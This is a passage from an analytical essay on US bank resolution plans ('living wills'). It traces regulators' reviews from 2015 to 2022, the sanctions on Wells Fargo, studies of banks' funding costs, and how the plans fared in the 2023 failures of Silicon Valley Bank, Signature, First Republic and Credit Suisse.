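The agencies told banks to consider several remedies, including a "contractually binding mechanism". This is usually a secured support agreement, which the parent signs while it is healthy, promising to pass money to its subsidiaries when a defined trigger occurs. The parent also pledges enough collateral to cover the whole promise and adjusts the amount as values change. The agreement may fix the damages in advance in case the parent doesn't pay.

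The collateral gives the subsidiaries a claim on particular assets, which puts them in a much stronger position than the parent's promise alone would. The earlier date also helps, because it is harder to portray a payment as a last-minute gift when the parent has been contractually obliged to make it for years.

JPMorgan was already developing an agreement of this kind in 2015, but the agencies found its analysis of possible legal challenges too limited and recorded this as a shortcoming. In its next full plan, JPMorgan Chase (2017) reported that it had made support for its main subsidiaries more certain and more timely.

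A secured support agreement comes closer to real pre-commitment than anything else in a living will. It gives a subsidiary a legal right to the promised money, which makes it harder for directors to ignore than a playbook. But the parent controls the subsidiary, and the two may share some directors, so the subsidiary may be slow to enforce its rights. A court could also still side with the parent's creditors. I expect the agreement to help most when directors want to follow the plan but worry about being sued for it.

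### Wells Fargo fails again

All five banks whose plans were rejected filed their fixes in October 2016. JPMorgan Chase (2016) said it had gone beyond the agencies' findings and completely reevaluated the main parts of its plan. Wells Fargo (2016) said it believed it had remedied its deficiencies.

The Federal Reserve and FDIC disagreed with Wells Fargo. On December 13 they passed the other four banks. They accepted that Wells Fargo had fixed its quality control, but found that it had not adequately dealt with shared services or legal structure (*Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). Much of its approach to legal structure consisted of a few sentences of aspirational guidance, according to American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted*.

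The agencies immediately barred Wells Fargo from establishing international bank entities or acquiring any nonbank subsidiary. They gave it until March 31, 2017 to submit a revised plan. If it failed, they would cap the assets of its nonbank and securities businesses at their September 2016 level. After two years, they could force it to divest.

This was the first sanction of a major American bank over its living will, as Heltman, Clozel and Berry noted in *Four Takeaways After Wells Failed Its Living Will Test*. They also reported that Karen Shaw Petrou, a financial policy analyst, attributed the result to regulators favoring single point of entry despite claiming to be neutral about strategy.

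The pattern fits her view. Early in 2016, Americans for Financial Reform (2016) counted six of the eight banks as using single point of entry. Bank of New York Mellon, one of the other two, switched to it after regulators rejected its plan in April, and its new plan passed. Wells Fargo kept a plan in which the FDIC would take over its main bank, run it temporarily as a "bridge bank", and sell it in regional pieces.

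But Wells Fargo may instead have failed because its strategy needed more preparation than it had done. A plan to break up a bank requires detailed knowledge of which services each piece depends on, and Wells Fargo hadn't finished identifying them. In the April letter, regulators told it to show that its regional strategy could work, but didn't tell it to choose a different one. One bank is too little evidence to determine which explanation is right.

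Wells Fargo filed again in March 2017. On April 24, the agencies reported in *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017) that the bank had fixed the remaining problems, and they lifted the restrictions, which had lasted a little over four months. In their letter, the agencies cited the bank's work on its legal structure and its better mapping of shared services, according to Fox Business' *Fed, FDIC Say Wells Fargo 'Remediated Deficiencies' in 2015 Living Will*.

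### Were the threats believable?

Robertson (2018), in *Blowing Hot Air*, argues that a regulator's credibility lies in what others expect it to do. She calls it an "invisible stick" because banks respond to the punishment they expect, even if the regulator never imposes it. A threat that seems too severe to carry out can make a regulator less credible, even one with full legal authority to act.

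Disbelief is particularly dangerous in banking because it can be self-fulfilling. If bankers expect the government to rescue any bank whose failure would cause chaos, they have a reason to make their banks larger and riskier. Their failure would then cause more chaos, which makes a rescue more likely.

Robertson tested the idea on the August 2014 letters by comparing the share prices of eleven large financial institutions that had received them with those of five just outside that group. If investors had learned something about the rejected plans, the two groups' share prices should have reacted differently, but they followed the same pattern. She concluded that investors had learned something about the regulators, and that they took the rejection as an empty statement.

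That reading is easy to accept for 2014, because the split finding carried no sanctions. Her study shows less about whether investors would dismiss a joint rejection that listed specific deficiencies and set a deadline. Running the same test on share prices in April and December 2016 would address that more directly.

The events of 2016 are hard to reconcile with a general claim that the agencies were bluffing. The agencies rejected five plans, and four of the banks fixed theirs adequately within six months. When the fifth, Wells Fargo, didn't, the agencies punished it, and it complied at the next deadline. The sanction was small enough to use without endangering the bank or the financial system, and Wells Fargo knew what the next sanction would be and when the agencies might impose it.

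It was also an unusually easy case. Wells Fargo was in the middle of a scandal over accounts its employees had opened without customers' permission, so few politicians were likely to defend it. The bank may have cared more about repairing its reputation and relations with regulators than about the restrictions. We therefore can't infer from its compliance how much it feared a forced sale.

The Wells Fargo case doesn't resolve Robertson's doubts about the heavier threats. The agencies never had to decide whether to make the bank sell anything, because it complied long before the two years were up. Nor does the case show that officials would let a giant bank fail without a bailout, the threat Zhang doubts most. Stopping a healthy bank from buying companies for four months does the public almost no harm, but officials would have to let a giant bank fail during a panic, while the failure was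 harming the public.

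## 2017 to 2022: what changed inside the banks, and how the rules were eased

Between 2017 and 2022, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC reviewed three more rounds of plans from the eight American banking groups they had judged in 2016. Each time they found shortcomings but no deficiencies.

| Review announced | Plans filed | Banks with deficiencies | Banks with shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 2017 | None | Four: Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo |
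| December 2019 | 2019 | None | Six: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, State Street, Wells Fargo |
| November 2022 | 2021 | None | One: Citigroup |

In the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce joint determinations for living wills* (2017), the agencies credited the banks with significant progress, such as changing their corporate structures so that investors could bear losses in an orderly way. A plan could evidently pass with much work left to do, since the agencies also listed four areas where all eight banks needed to do more: moving cash within the group, having enough resources in the subsidiaries to absorb losses, dealing with derivatives, and handling payments and settling trades.

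The agencies found shortcomings at six banks in 2019, up from four in 2017, but the weakness was of a different kind. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies find no deficiencies in resolution plans from the largest banks* (2019), the six banks could not reliably produce the data their strategies needed under stress, such as the capital and liquidity of particular subsidiaries. A bank with a filing trigger of $76 billion has to know in a crisis whether it has $80 billion or $70 billion. All four banks with shortcomings in 2017 had fixed them. The number of shortcomings is therefore a poor measure of whether banks were improving.

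By 2022 only Citigroup's plan had a shortcoming, although in 2016 it had been the only one of the eight plans that neither agency rejected. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review for largest and most complex* (2022) reports that all six banks with shortcomings in 2019, including Citigroup, had dealt with them, but that the agencies still had concerns about the quality and management of Citigroup's data.

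Regulators knew about this problem before the living will review. The Federal Reserve had raised it in an enforcement action in October 2020, the same month as the OCC's own order against Citibank. The OCC's acting head, Michael Hsu, later linked the review's finding to that order (OCC, 2022). The review did make clear that bad data in the ordinary business could also undermine the plan.

In 2019 the agencies said they expected their review of the next plans to focus on testing the banks' capabilities. In 2022 they said they expected the review after that one to include "expanded testing". The 2022 announcement gave no test results, so the public mostly had to rely on the agencies' statements about what the banks could do.

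Smaller and foreign banks had mixed results. In March 2017 the agencies found shortcomings at only one of 16 mostly regional banks and let the other 15 file slimmer plans next time, according to the National Law Review (2017). Two years later they found none at 14 regional and credit card banks, the ABA Banking Journal reported. But in December 2018 they found shortcomings at Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Credit Suisse did worse in December 2022, when the agencies found two deficiencies in its plan. These concerned its cash flow forecasts and the governance of its American operations, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review for certain domestic and foreign* (2022).

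### Fewer banks, longer gaps

Congress and the agencies eased the requirements during the same years. According to Reg Report's *Citigroup cited as lone large, complex bank with ‘shortcoming’* (2022), Congress raised the asset threshold for holding-company plans from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018, after which banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets had to file only if the Federal Reserve designated them.

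*Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018) lists 23 publicly traded American banks that had to file living wills under the original rules. At their 2011 sizes, nine would still have to file automatically under the new threshold, eight would have to file only if the Federal Reserve required it, and six would be exempt. Many of these banks changed size before 2018, so the actual numbers would differ.

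The agencies' 2019 rule then replaced annual filing with the current schedule, under which the most complex banks file every two years and the others every three. It also let a third group of smaller firms file abbreviated plans.

There was a good case for the longer cycle. Annual filing had left banks little time to act on feedback, and in practice the eight largest were already filing full plans two years apart. The drawback is that regulators may be relying on an outdated description of a bank.

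The higher threshold is more controversial. Regulators found few faults with regional banks' plans, which might mean that those banks are easier to wind down or that regulators looked less closely. Zhang would extend the requirements to more banks, because he thinks regulators need to practise on failures small enough that they would dare to allow them.

The plans took a lot of time and money. Regulators had estimated that a credible plan might take up to 12,400 hours, although a complex bank might need much more (Baradaran 2014, *Regulation by Hypothetical*). GAO later found that companies were spending between 55,000 and about a million hours a year, according to Zhang. Annual costs ranged from $500,000 to $105 million, including up to $25 million for outside lawyers and consultants. The Federal Reserve had 144 people assessing plans in 2015.

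Zhang counted 914 plans from 163 institutions between July 2012 and December 2023, including holding-company and insured-bank plans. Filings peaked at 175 a year in 2014 and 2015 and fell to four in 2020. The 2020 figure exaggerates the effect of the looser rules, because the largest American banks were between filing dates that year. Four foreign banks had to file limited plans that July, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Complete Resolution Plan Evaluations and Extend Deadline for Certain Firms* (2019), and those were probably the only four plans filed that year. But banks filed only 19 plans in 2023, about a ninth of the peak.

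### Did investors stop expecting bailouts?

Investors who expect the government to rescue a bank will accept a lower return for funding it. If living wills make a rescue less likely, investors should demand a higher return, so a rise in the bank's cost of capital would be a sign that the living wills are working.

Cetorelli and Traina looked for this effect in data on 159 banks from 2009 to 2016. They used a method called synthetic control because the 23 banks that had to file plans were much larger than the rest, which would have made a simple comparison misleading. For each bank that filed, they built a blend of banks that didn't, weighted to match the bank's cost of capital and other features before the rules applied. They then measured how far the bank and its blend moved apart afterward.

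Cetorelli and Traina estimated that living wills raised the average bank's cost of capital by 22 basis points (0.22 percentage points), about a tenth of its total funding costs. This implies that the banks lost a subsidy of about $42 billion a year. The effect was larger at banks that had posed more risk to the financial system in 2011. The cost of equity, the return that shareholders require, rose by about 80 basis points. The cost of deposits hardly changed, as expected, since deposit insurance already protects most depositors. The published version of the paper (2021) gives the same estimate for the cost of capital.

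This is the best evidence in favor of living wills, but it has several weaknesses. One is that the comparison banks were far too small, even after weighting. The banks that filed had an average stock market value of about $40.6 billion, against $8.9 billion for the weighted blends of comparison banks. Weighting couldn't fix this because every bank like JPMorgan had to write a living will.

Large banks also faced new stress tests and stricter capital and liquidity rules in the same period. Cetorelli and Traina rely partly on differences in when banks had to start filing living wills. But all the starting dates fell between July 2012 and December 2013, and the data are annual, so it is hard to separate the effect of living wills from that of other changes. Cetorelli and Traina argue that rules that make banks safer should lower the cost of capital, and that their estimate is therefore, if anything,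 too low.

Simple arithmetic with their averages suggests the opposite. Before the first plans, the 23 banks got about 11 percent of their funding from shareholders, who required a return of about 10 percent. The rest came from depositors and lenders at about 1 percent. With that mix, an 80 basis point rise in the cost of equity adds only about 9 basis points to the overall cost of funding.

Cetorelli and Traina also found that the banks reduced their leverage by about 1.5 percent. If this means that 1.5 percent of their funding moved from debt to equity, it adds about 13 basis points to their funding costs, because equity costs more than debt. Together, the two effects come to 22 basis points. The calculation is rough, partly because leverage fell that far only toward the end of the period. But stricter capital rules push banks toward more equity, which would make their funding more expensive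 even if expectations of bailouts had not changed.

The 9 basis points are harder to explain away. Shareholders take less risk when a bank has less debt, so they should have accepted a lower return, but they required a higher one.

The results for individual banks are a little odd too. The largest increase, 88 basis points, was at Discover Financial, a credit card company with $69 billion in assets. Citigroup, with $1.9 trillion, had an increase of 76 basis points, and Wells Fargo had one of only 9. It is hard to believe that investors had expected a bailout of Discover more than one of Citigroup.

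By contrast, Suska cites a study of bond prices by Viral Acharya and colleagues that found virtually no change in expectations of government support after Dodd-Frank. But Cetorelli and Traina note that the study focused on the period around the law's passage, about two years before any bank filed a plan, so it has little bearing on the plans.

In 2021 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, evaluated the reforms for too-big-to-fail banks as a package. These included extra capital, debt that can absorb losses, closer supervision and resolution planning. The board concluded that banks had become more resilient and easier to resolve, though gaps remained. Since the same banks faced all these reforms at roughly the same time, the evaluation can't show how much of the improvement came from living wills.

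### Did the banks become simpler?

Cetorelli and Traina say that banks seem to have simplified themselves, as David Skeel had hoped. They mention a fall in the number of subsidiaries but give no figures. Zhang cites a 2017 article by Monica Burks, who described how the living-will process led one large bank to streamline and downsize.

The number of subsidiaries is an imperfect measure of how easily a bank can be wound down. Closing hundreds of dormant companies could make no difference, while removing one company from the chain between JPMorgan's parent and its London dealer might help a great deal. The agencies' 2017 statement that banks had changed their structures to let investors absorb losses is more relevant, although the agencies were partly judging their own program.

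Other rules pushed banks in this direction. In 2015 the Federal Reserve proposed that the largest groups hold more long-term debt and keep their parent companies free of certain complications. In September 2017 it issued a final rule restricting the terms of these groups' derivatives contracts, which dealt with another obstacle the living will reviews had identified.

The changes most clearly due to living wills are those that regulators demanded after reading a particular bank's plan. Wells Fargo's repairs to its legal structure and shared services are good evidence that the process changed at least one bank, though nobody can say how much safer it made the financial system.

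### Paper plans for imagined crises

Baradaran doubts that planning of this kind can work. She calls living wills and stress tests "regulation by hypothetical", because regulators use them to regulate banks today based on predictions about future crises. Harsher scenarios would help if banks failed to foresee 2008 because they considered only mild ones, but better scenarios won't solve the problem if nobody can foresee an unprecedented crisis.

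Baradaran compared living wills to the oil industry's spill plans. After the BP spill of 2010, members of Congress examined the plans of five large oil companies. Four of the plans included measures to protect walruses, sea lions or seals, none of which live in the Gulf of Mexico. The same small Texas contractor had written all five. Congressman Henry Waxman called them "paper exercises". Baradaran saw a similar danger in banking, where she said one law firm had drafted all the living wills.

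She also argues that plans leave out how people behave. After a large loss, a fund manager might sell, hedge, or double the bet to try to win the money back. Each choice would affect different markets, but a plan built around balance sheets doesn't predict which one the manager will make. Critics she cites complain that the executives who would have to respond to a crisis didn't prepare the plans.

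Baradaran wrote in 2014, when regulators had given banks little feedback and no plan had led to structural changes. The joint rejections of 2016 addressed part of her complaint, because a bank can't satisfy regulators with boilerplate if they check how many days its cash forecast covers. The 2019 demand for better data went further, because being able to produce accurate figures under pressure is useful in many crises, including ones nobody predicted.

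Her worry about false reassurance is harder to dismiss. She compares living wills to Potemkin villages, the sham settlements a Russian minister supposedly built to impress visitors. When regulators approve a plan, investors may conclude that the bank is safe and that the government will stand behind it. They might then lend more carelessly and later demand a rescue, arguing that they had relied on the regulators' judgement.

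If approval works this way, it should make funding cheaper. Cetorelli and Traina found that living wills made funding more expensive, but their data end in 2016, before the agencies first cleared all eight banks of deficiencies. The study covers years of criticism and rejection, so it can't show how several rounds of approval affected investors' expectations.

Zhang accepts that living wills might improve how banks are run, but expects the effect to be tiny. The plans act as a tax on complexity, because more complicated banks have to spend more on them. He says this tax probably shrinks once a bank has a plan it can update, so the first three or four years may be a burden, but the tenth or eleventh should be much easier. He also thinks regulators lost much of their power to demand better plans when they set the plans aside in the 2023 crisis.

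The incentives may be worse than Zhang suggests. Suska observes that a bank can profit from seeming too big to fail, and a convincing living will could remove that advantage. Cetorelli and Traina put Citigroup's lost subsidy at about $14.2 billion a year. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, it would far exceed the $105 million spent preparing the most expensive plan. Such a bank has a reason to write a plan that satisfies regulators without convincing its lenders.

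### Suska's more modest defence

Suska agrees with the critics that living wills don't end the problem of banks that are too big to fail. Even when a bank has a plan for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve can make emergency loans, the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to pay a failed company's creditors, and Congress can pass another bailout. He defends living wills for smaller benefits. For example, they provide a baseline for judging what officials do in a crisis, although most of each plan is confidential.

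Suska thinks the main benefit of living wills is the information they give regulators. Kimberly Summe, a former Lehman executive, objected that regulators already had huge amounts of data about Lehman and did nothing with it. Suska replies that having data is different from having data you can act on, and that living wills help regulators work out what else to ask for. The 2019 and 2022 reviews partly support him, because they revealed or confirmed that some banks couldn't reliably produce the figures their own plans needed. Suska also hopes regulators will eventually be able to use computers to search this information for warning signs and adjust each bank's requirements, though he admits that working out how is a challenge.

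Suska's other argument is that planning for a bank's failure could make its executives less overconfident, as a premortem does for people about to make a decision. In a premortem, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein recommend, people imagine that a year has passed and the decision led to disaster, then spend a few minutes writing a history of what went wrong. If executives become even slightly less sure of a bailout, they may take fewer risks.

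The exercise only works on the people who do it. A chief executive who spends an afternoon working out how the bank ran out of cash may well become more cautious, but one who just approves a document that lawyers wrote probably won't. Baradaran proposes borrowing war games from the military to simulate how managers would respond as a crisis unfolds. The crisis would still be imagined, but regulators could see what the bank's managers decide as its finances worsen.

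## March 2023: what happened to the plans when banks failed

In the spring of 2023, after regulators had spent more than a decade planning for bank failures, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed in the United States, and Credit Suisse had to be sold in a weekend in Switzerland. Together the four had more than $1 trillion in assets, according to FSI's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), a summary for bank supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank had filed a plan three months before it failed, and Credit Suisse's supervisor had declared its emergency plan ready to use.

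### Silicon Valley Bank's first plan

Silicon Valley Bank served venture capital investors and the technology companies they fund. It had about $209 billion in assets, so its parent was too small to have to file a holding-company plan. Since 2018, that requirement had been automatic only for companies with at least $250 billion. The bank itself had to file an insured-bank plan with the FDIC because its assets had passed $100 billion in 2021. It filed its first one in December 2022.

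Silicon Valley Bank's plan gave the FDIC several options, including selling the whole bank or selling it in parts. The bank believed these would allow a resolution that "preserves value and minimizes disruption", according to the extract that Zhang reprints. But the plan named no potential buyers, and it didn't explain how much cash the bank would need or where it would come from. An FDIC official later said the plan "was not of the best quality", according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024). JPMorgan had been just as vague about buyers in 2012, but it then received several rounds of criticism. The FDIC takes about four months to review an insured-bank plan, and Silicon Valley Bank failed three months after submitting its plan.

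A better plan might not have stopped the panic either. In January 2023 the FDIC (2023) said these plans were meant to give depositors timely access to their insured deposits, get the most for the bank's assets and limit creditors' losses. More than 90 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, so the first aim covered only a small part of the money, and the owners of the rest had good reason to withdraw it.

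### From Wednesday to Monday

On Wednesday, March 8, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of about $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. On Thursday its share price fell 60 percent and depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. They were set to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday morning, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). The two sums together equaled about two-thirds of the bank's assets. The bank struggled to borrow from the Federal Reserve because it had not tested its ability to do so in 2022 and did not have the right collateral in place.

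The FDIC learned on Thursday that the bank might fail. Staff in the division that handles failed banks' assets and claims saw the bank's plan for the first time that day.

On Friday, California's regulator closed the bank and the FDIC took over. At first the FDIC followed the ordinary law, which requires it to choose the resolution that costs the insurance fund least. It moved the insured deposits to a new temporary institution. Uninsured depositors would get part of their money within a week, and a certificate for a share of whatever the FDIC later recovered.

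That approach lasted two days. Signature Bank in New York also faced a run, and First Republic in San Francisco had lost about $25 billion in deposits on Friday. The FDIC's board met from 5:02 to 5:17 p.m. on Sunday, according to the FDIC's *Minutes of the March 12, 2023 Special Meeting* (2023). Two of its five members were attending their first meeting. The board voted unanimously to recommend a systemic risk exception, which frees the FDIC from the least-cost rule when following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The Federal Reserve's board made the same recommendation, and the Treasury Secretary approved the exception for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature.

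The government then guaranteed every deposit at both banks. The Federal Reserve also announced a program to lend to eligible banks for up to a year against high-quality securities. The loans were based on the securities' face value, so a bank could borrow against bonds that had fallen in price without having to sell them.

On Monday the FDIC moved all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits to a bridge bank, and customers could use their accounts again, JD Supra reported. First Citizens Bank bought the deposits and loans on March 26, and the FDIC agreed to share some of the losses.

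Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion. In May the FDIC attributed $14.2 billion to protecting the bank's uninsured depositors and another $1.6 billion to protecting Signature's. Other banks have to repay these two amounts through a special charge. The bailout covered depositors but not shareholders, who lost their investments, and most senior executives lost their jobs.

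### What plans did the other banks have?

| Bank | Assets at failure | Insured-bank plan | Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | $209 billion | First plan, filed December 2022 | 1 day | Bridge bank, sold after 16 days |
| Signature Bank | $110 billion | None; first due June 2023 | 2 days | Bridge bank, sold after 8 days |
| First Republic Bank | $229 billion | Third plan, filed December 2022 | About 7 weeks | Sold to JPMorgan on the day it closed, May 1 |

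The FDIC sold Signature in half the time it took to sell Silicon Valley Bank, even though only Silicon Valley Bank had a plan. First Republic had the most mature plan and needed no systemic risk exception, but its failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $13 billion. Both comparisons are weak evidence of whether the plans helped, because Signature was about half the size of Silicon Valley Bank, and First Republic failed after seven weeks of warning, when the Federal Reserve's new lending program was already running.

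The FDIC had little to work with partly because it had suspended the filing of insured-bank plans in November 2018 while it considered changing the rules. It did not lift the suspension for banks with more than $100 billion in assets until January 2021. The FDIC Office of Inspector General estimated that, without the suspension, Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic would probably have filed plans in 2019 and Signature in 2021.

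The FDIC's own preparations were unfinished too. Its model timeline allowed up to 90 days for the last stage before a large regional bank failed. The branch that resolves such banks had 28 vacancies among its 97 positions. Its draft guides were six months old and still had 35 high-priority gaps. Staff in the other main division were generally unfamiliar with the guides, so they used procedures designed for smaller banks.

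Some preparation was useful. The FDIC had templates for setting up a bridge bank, which helped it open two within days. Financial Stability Board reviewers also found that the filed plans were a helpful starting point for understanding the banks, though the FDIC had no time to check whether the plans were reliable. Travis Hill, one of the two new board members that Sunday, was running the FDIC by 2025. Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill highlights lessons from large bank failures and resolution planning reforms* (2025) reports his view that 2023 showed how costly bridge banks are and that the best outcome is generally a weekend sale. A weekend sale requires a list of likely buyers and data to show them, and Silicon Valley Bank's plan lacked even the list.

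### Credit Suisse had a plan that was ready

Credit Suisse is a much better test of living wills, because regulators in several countries had worked on its plan for years. Zhang reports that in 2022 the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, called the bank's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement". FINMA was more guarded about resolving the whole global group, noting "continued progress" but some unfinished work on valuation and restructuring.

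The strategy was a Swiss form of single point of entry. FINMA would cancel the parent company's shares and convert its bonds into new shares, a step called a bail-in. The bondholders would then own the bank, which would stay open.

In October 2022, rumors about Credit Suisse's solvency helped drive withdrawals of up to 15 billion Swiss francs (roughly $15 billion) a day. The bank survived the withdrawals because it held a large stock of liquid assets. FINMA had already begun intensive crisis meetings with foreign regulators that summer, and it had the bank valued for a bail-in in November and again in March 2023.

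The second run on Credit Suisse began on Wednesday, March 15, after the American failures, a delay in the bank's annual report and a large shareholder's public refusal to invest more. Credit Suisse asked the Swiss central bank for up to 50 billion francs. That evening the authorities announced that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. On Saturday morning foreign regulators received near-final documents for a bail-in, and by Sunday the Swiss authorities had two options they could carry out. They had rejected nationalization early on.

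| | Prepared bail-in | Merger with UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive 3 billion francs in UBS shares |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds | Lose everything | Lose everything, about 16 billion francs |
| Holders of other bail-in bonds | Become the new owners | Keep their bonds |
| Public support | A liquidity facility of 100 billion francs | Two liquidity facilities of up to 100 billion francs each, and a guarantee of up to 9 billion francs against losses |
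| The bank on Monday | Open, with new management and far more capital than a large bank normally holds | Open, awaiting takeover by UBS |

The Swiss authorities chose to merge Credit Suisse with UBS, and used an emergency decree to remove the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger. Losses also did not follow the usual order, since Credit Suisse's shareholders kept something while some of its bondholders lost everything.

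The Financial Stability Board reports several reasons for the choice. The Swiss authorities thought a merger would provide immediate certainty. They feared that converting more than 50 billion francs of bonds would spread trouble through already nervous markets, and they doubted that customers would trust a recapitalized Credit Suisse standing alone. The conversion also carried legal risks, because many bondholders were American and it had to comply with US securities law.

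Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said that winding up a bank like this was legally possible, but that "the economic damage would be considerable" (BusinessLIVE, 2023). Her objection applies more to liquidation than to the plan FINMA had prepared, which would have kept the bank open.

Nobody knows whether a bail-in would have persuaded customers to stay. FINMA judged that Credit Suisse was no longer viable because it was running out of cash, though its capital was still above the required level. A bail-in would have added a great deal of capital, which the bank wasn't short of. Large investors whom the Financial Stability Board interviewed in July had mostly expected a bail-in and saw the bank's troubles as specific to it, but by then the markets had calmed down.

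### Too scared to use?

Zhang thinks the two cases support his doubt that officials would try an untested tool in a panic. His paper, *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, takes its title from the boxer's remark that everyone has a plan until they get punched in the mouth. When a bank starts to fail, officials can't tell whether the problem is confined to that bank, and a wrong guess could cause a recession. Lobbying also starts at once. By the day Silicon Valley Bank closed, the investors David Sacks and Bill Ackman had both publicly called on the government to step in.

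Silicon Valley Bank is weaker evidence for this than Zhang suggests. He writes that regulators "threw out the resolution playbook", whereas the Financial Stability Board says that the FDIC "ran its resolution playbooks" for both bridge banks. The Board is closer to the truth on the mechanics. The FDIC seized the bank, replaced its leaders, ran it for two weeks and sold it, using powers it has long had. It abandoned only the part of the playbook that imposes losses on uninsured depositors, though this was the part that mattered most to those depositors.

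Zhang also argues that the failure was a good opportunity to use the Dodd-Frank tools. But the bank's parent had no holding-company plan. Title II lets the FDIC take over a failed parent, but the run was on the bank, which the FDIC could already seize. The only plan available was an unreviewed first draft of a different kind, so the case is weak evidence of whether regulators would ignore a mature plan.

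Credit Suisse fits his argument much better, but the Financial Stability Board says the bail-in was an "executable alternative", and FINMA says it would have gone ahead that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. The Board adds that preparation gave the authorities more choices. Years of work on valuation, liquidity reporting and legal structure helped even without a bail-in, and the government could create the new liquidity facility quickly because it had already drafted a law for one.

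This is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't rebut Zhang. The Board was reviewing its own international standard, in consultation with the authorities involved, so it had some stake in finding that the standard worked. Even if the Board is right, it has shown that the plan could have worked, not that officials were willing to use it. If anything, the plan's readiness strengthens Zhang's argument, because the Swiss couldn't blame their choice on poor preparation.

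The terms of the merger offer another clue, because a government that is prepared to use its plan can walk away from a buyer who asks for too much. UBS was reluctant, and Zhang describes the authorities meeting one demand after another, including the guarantee against losses. UBS may not have believed the authorities would choose the bail-in. It may also have asked for so much because it had only days to examine a troubled bank. It gave up the guarantee voluntarily that August.

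One authority, the Bank of England, did use its resolution powers that month. Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary had only about £11.6 billion in assets, and on Friday, March 10, the Bank of England announced that it planned to put the subsidiary through insolvency. It prepared other options over the weekend, and by Monday it had used its powers to transfer the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. So officials will sometimes use these tools during a panic, at least on a small bank with a willing buyer.

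### When many banks are in trouble at once

Zhang also argues that a plan for one firm can't end a panic about many. In 2012 supervisors told each bank to assume that it alone was in trouble. On March 12, 2023, the FDIC board found that conditions threatened "a significant number" of insured banks. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of banks' bonds across the industry, and other regional banks also relied on uninsured deposits.

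Suppose a company has $5 million above the insurance limit at a healthy regional bank. It sees Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors lose 10 percent and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its own bank will fail the same way. Its expected loss is $25,000 and moving the money takes an hour, so moving it is sensible. If enough companies do the same, the bank fails. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies even if Silicon Valley Bank's resolution is perfectly orderly. Evidence that uninsured depositors will get all their money back would change the company's mind, and the government provided that evidence on Sunday.

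Zhang gives earlier examples of responses that covered the whole system, such as the creation of federal deposit insurance in 1933 and the Federal Reserve's lending to entire markets in 2008. He accepts that a tool for one firm may be enough when the trouble is confined to that firm, but his examples are less convincing. When Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, was failing in 1984, the FDIC promised to protect all its depositors and creditors. In 1998, fourteen firms put $3.6 billion into the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management after meetings hosted by the New York Fed. Both rescues succeeded, but neither shows that officials can impose losses on a giant firm's creditors without frightening everyone else.

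He also considers Credit Suisse's troubles isolated. If he is right, the Swiss authorities must have set their plan aside because of how much they were willing to risk, not because the crisis was spreading.

### The regulator has to be credible too

In normal times, a government benefits from insisting that uninsured depositors and bondholders will bear losses. On that Sunday in March, American officials could either hold to that position and risk runs across the country, or protect uninsured depositors at a cost of about $16 billion, which other banks would repay. Protecting them may well have been the right decision. But depositors can predict that officials will do this, so they will have less reason to be careful next time. Adam Levitin had warned in his 2011 article that the "financial Ulysses cannot be bound to the mast", meaning that a government cannot bind itself in advance to refuse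 a rescue.

A plan's credibility therefore depends on whether officials are willing to let it go ahead. Even if a bank simplifies its structure, holds enough cash and produces perfect data, officials may prefer a merger and leave the plan unused. A government with the power to make an AI company withdraw a model might likewise hesitate if hospitals and businesses had come to depend on it.

Making the plan less frightening to follow would probably help more than telling officials to be braver. The Financial Stability Board wants authorities to have public liquidity support ready, settle foreign legal questions in advance and prepare more than one strategy. Swiss authorities, for example, had not planned to sell Credit Suisse through resolution because they thought the bank was too large and complex. The Board also says the three American banks would have benefited from more long-term debt.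 Holders of that debt would lose their money before uninsured depositors, so officials would have less reason to fear a run.

### Practising on smaller banks

Zhang proposes giving regulators practice by having Congress lower the threshold for the Dodd-Frank regime from $250 billion to between $10 billion and $50 billion. A threshold of $25 billion, his example, would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. Regulators could start with the smaller ones and move to larger ones as they gained skill and confidence.

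The British sale gives this some support, but the FDIC's experience is less encouraging. Since 2010 it has dealt with 373 failures of banks below $10 billion, none of which received special treatment. Yet in 2023 its staff fell back on procedures from smaller failures because they didn't know the ones for large banks, so skill with small failures doesn't automatically carry over to large ones. Zhang also admits that resolving very small banks would prove nothing about large ones, and investors who watch regulators let a $30 billion bank fail could still expect them to rescue a $3 trillion one.

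Practice might still be useful, since a regulator that has never used a tool on a mid-sized bank is unlikely to use it first on JPMorgan. But regulators can practice only if suitable banks fail at suitable times. Zhang sees no hope of this in Switzerland, where UBS is the only large bank left and there would be no larger Swiss bank to buy it if it failed.

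## 2024 to 2026: from written plans to tests of what a bank can do

Regulators can make a large bank rehearse parts of its plan while it is healthy. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC had been promising more of these rehearsals since 2019. They describe one in detail in their June 2024 letters on the plans that the eight largest American banking groups filed in July 2023.

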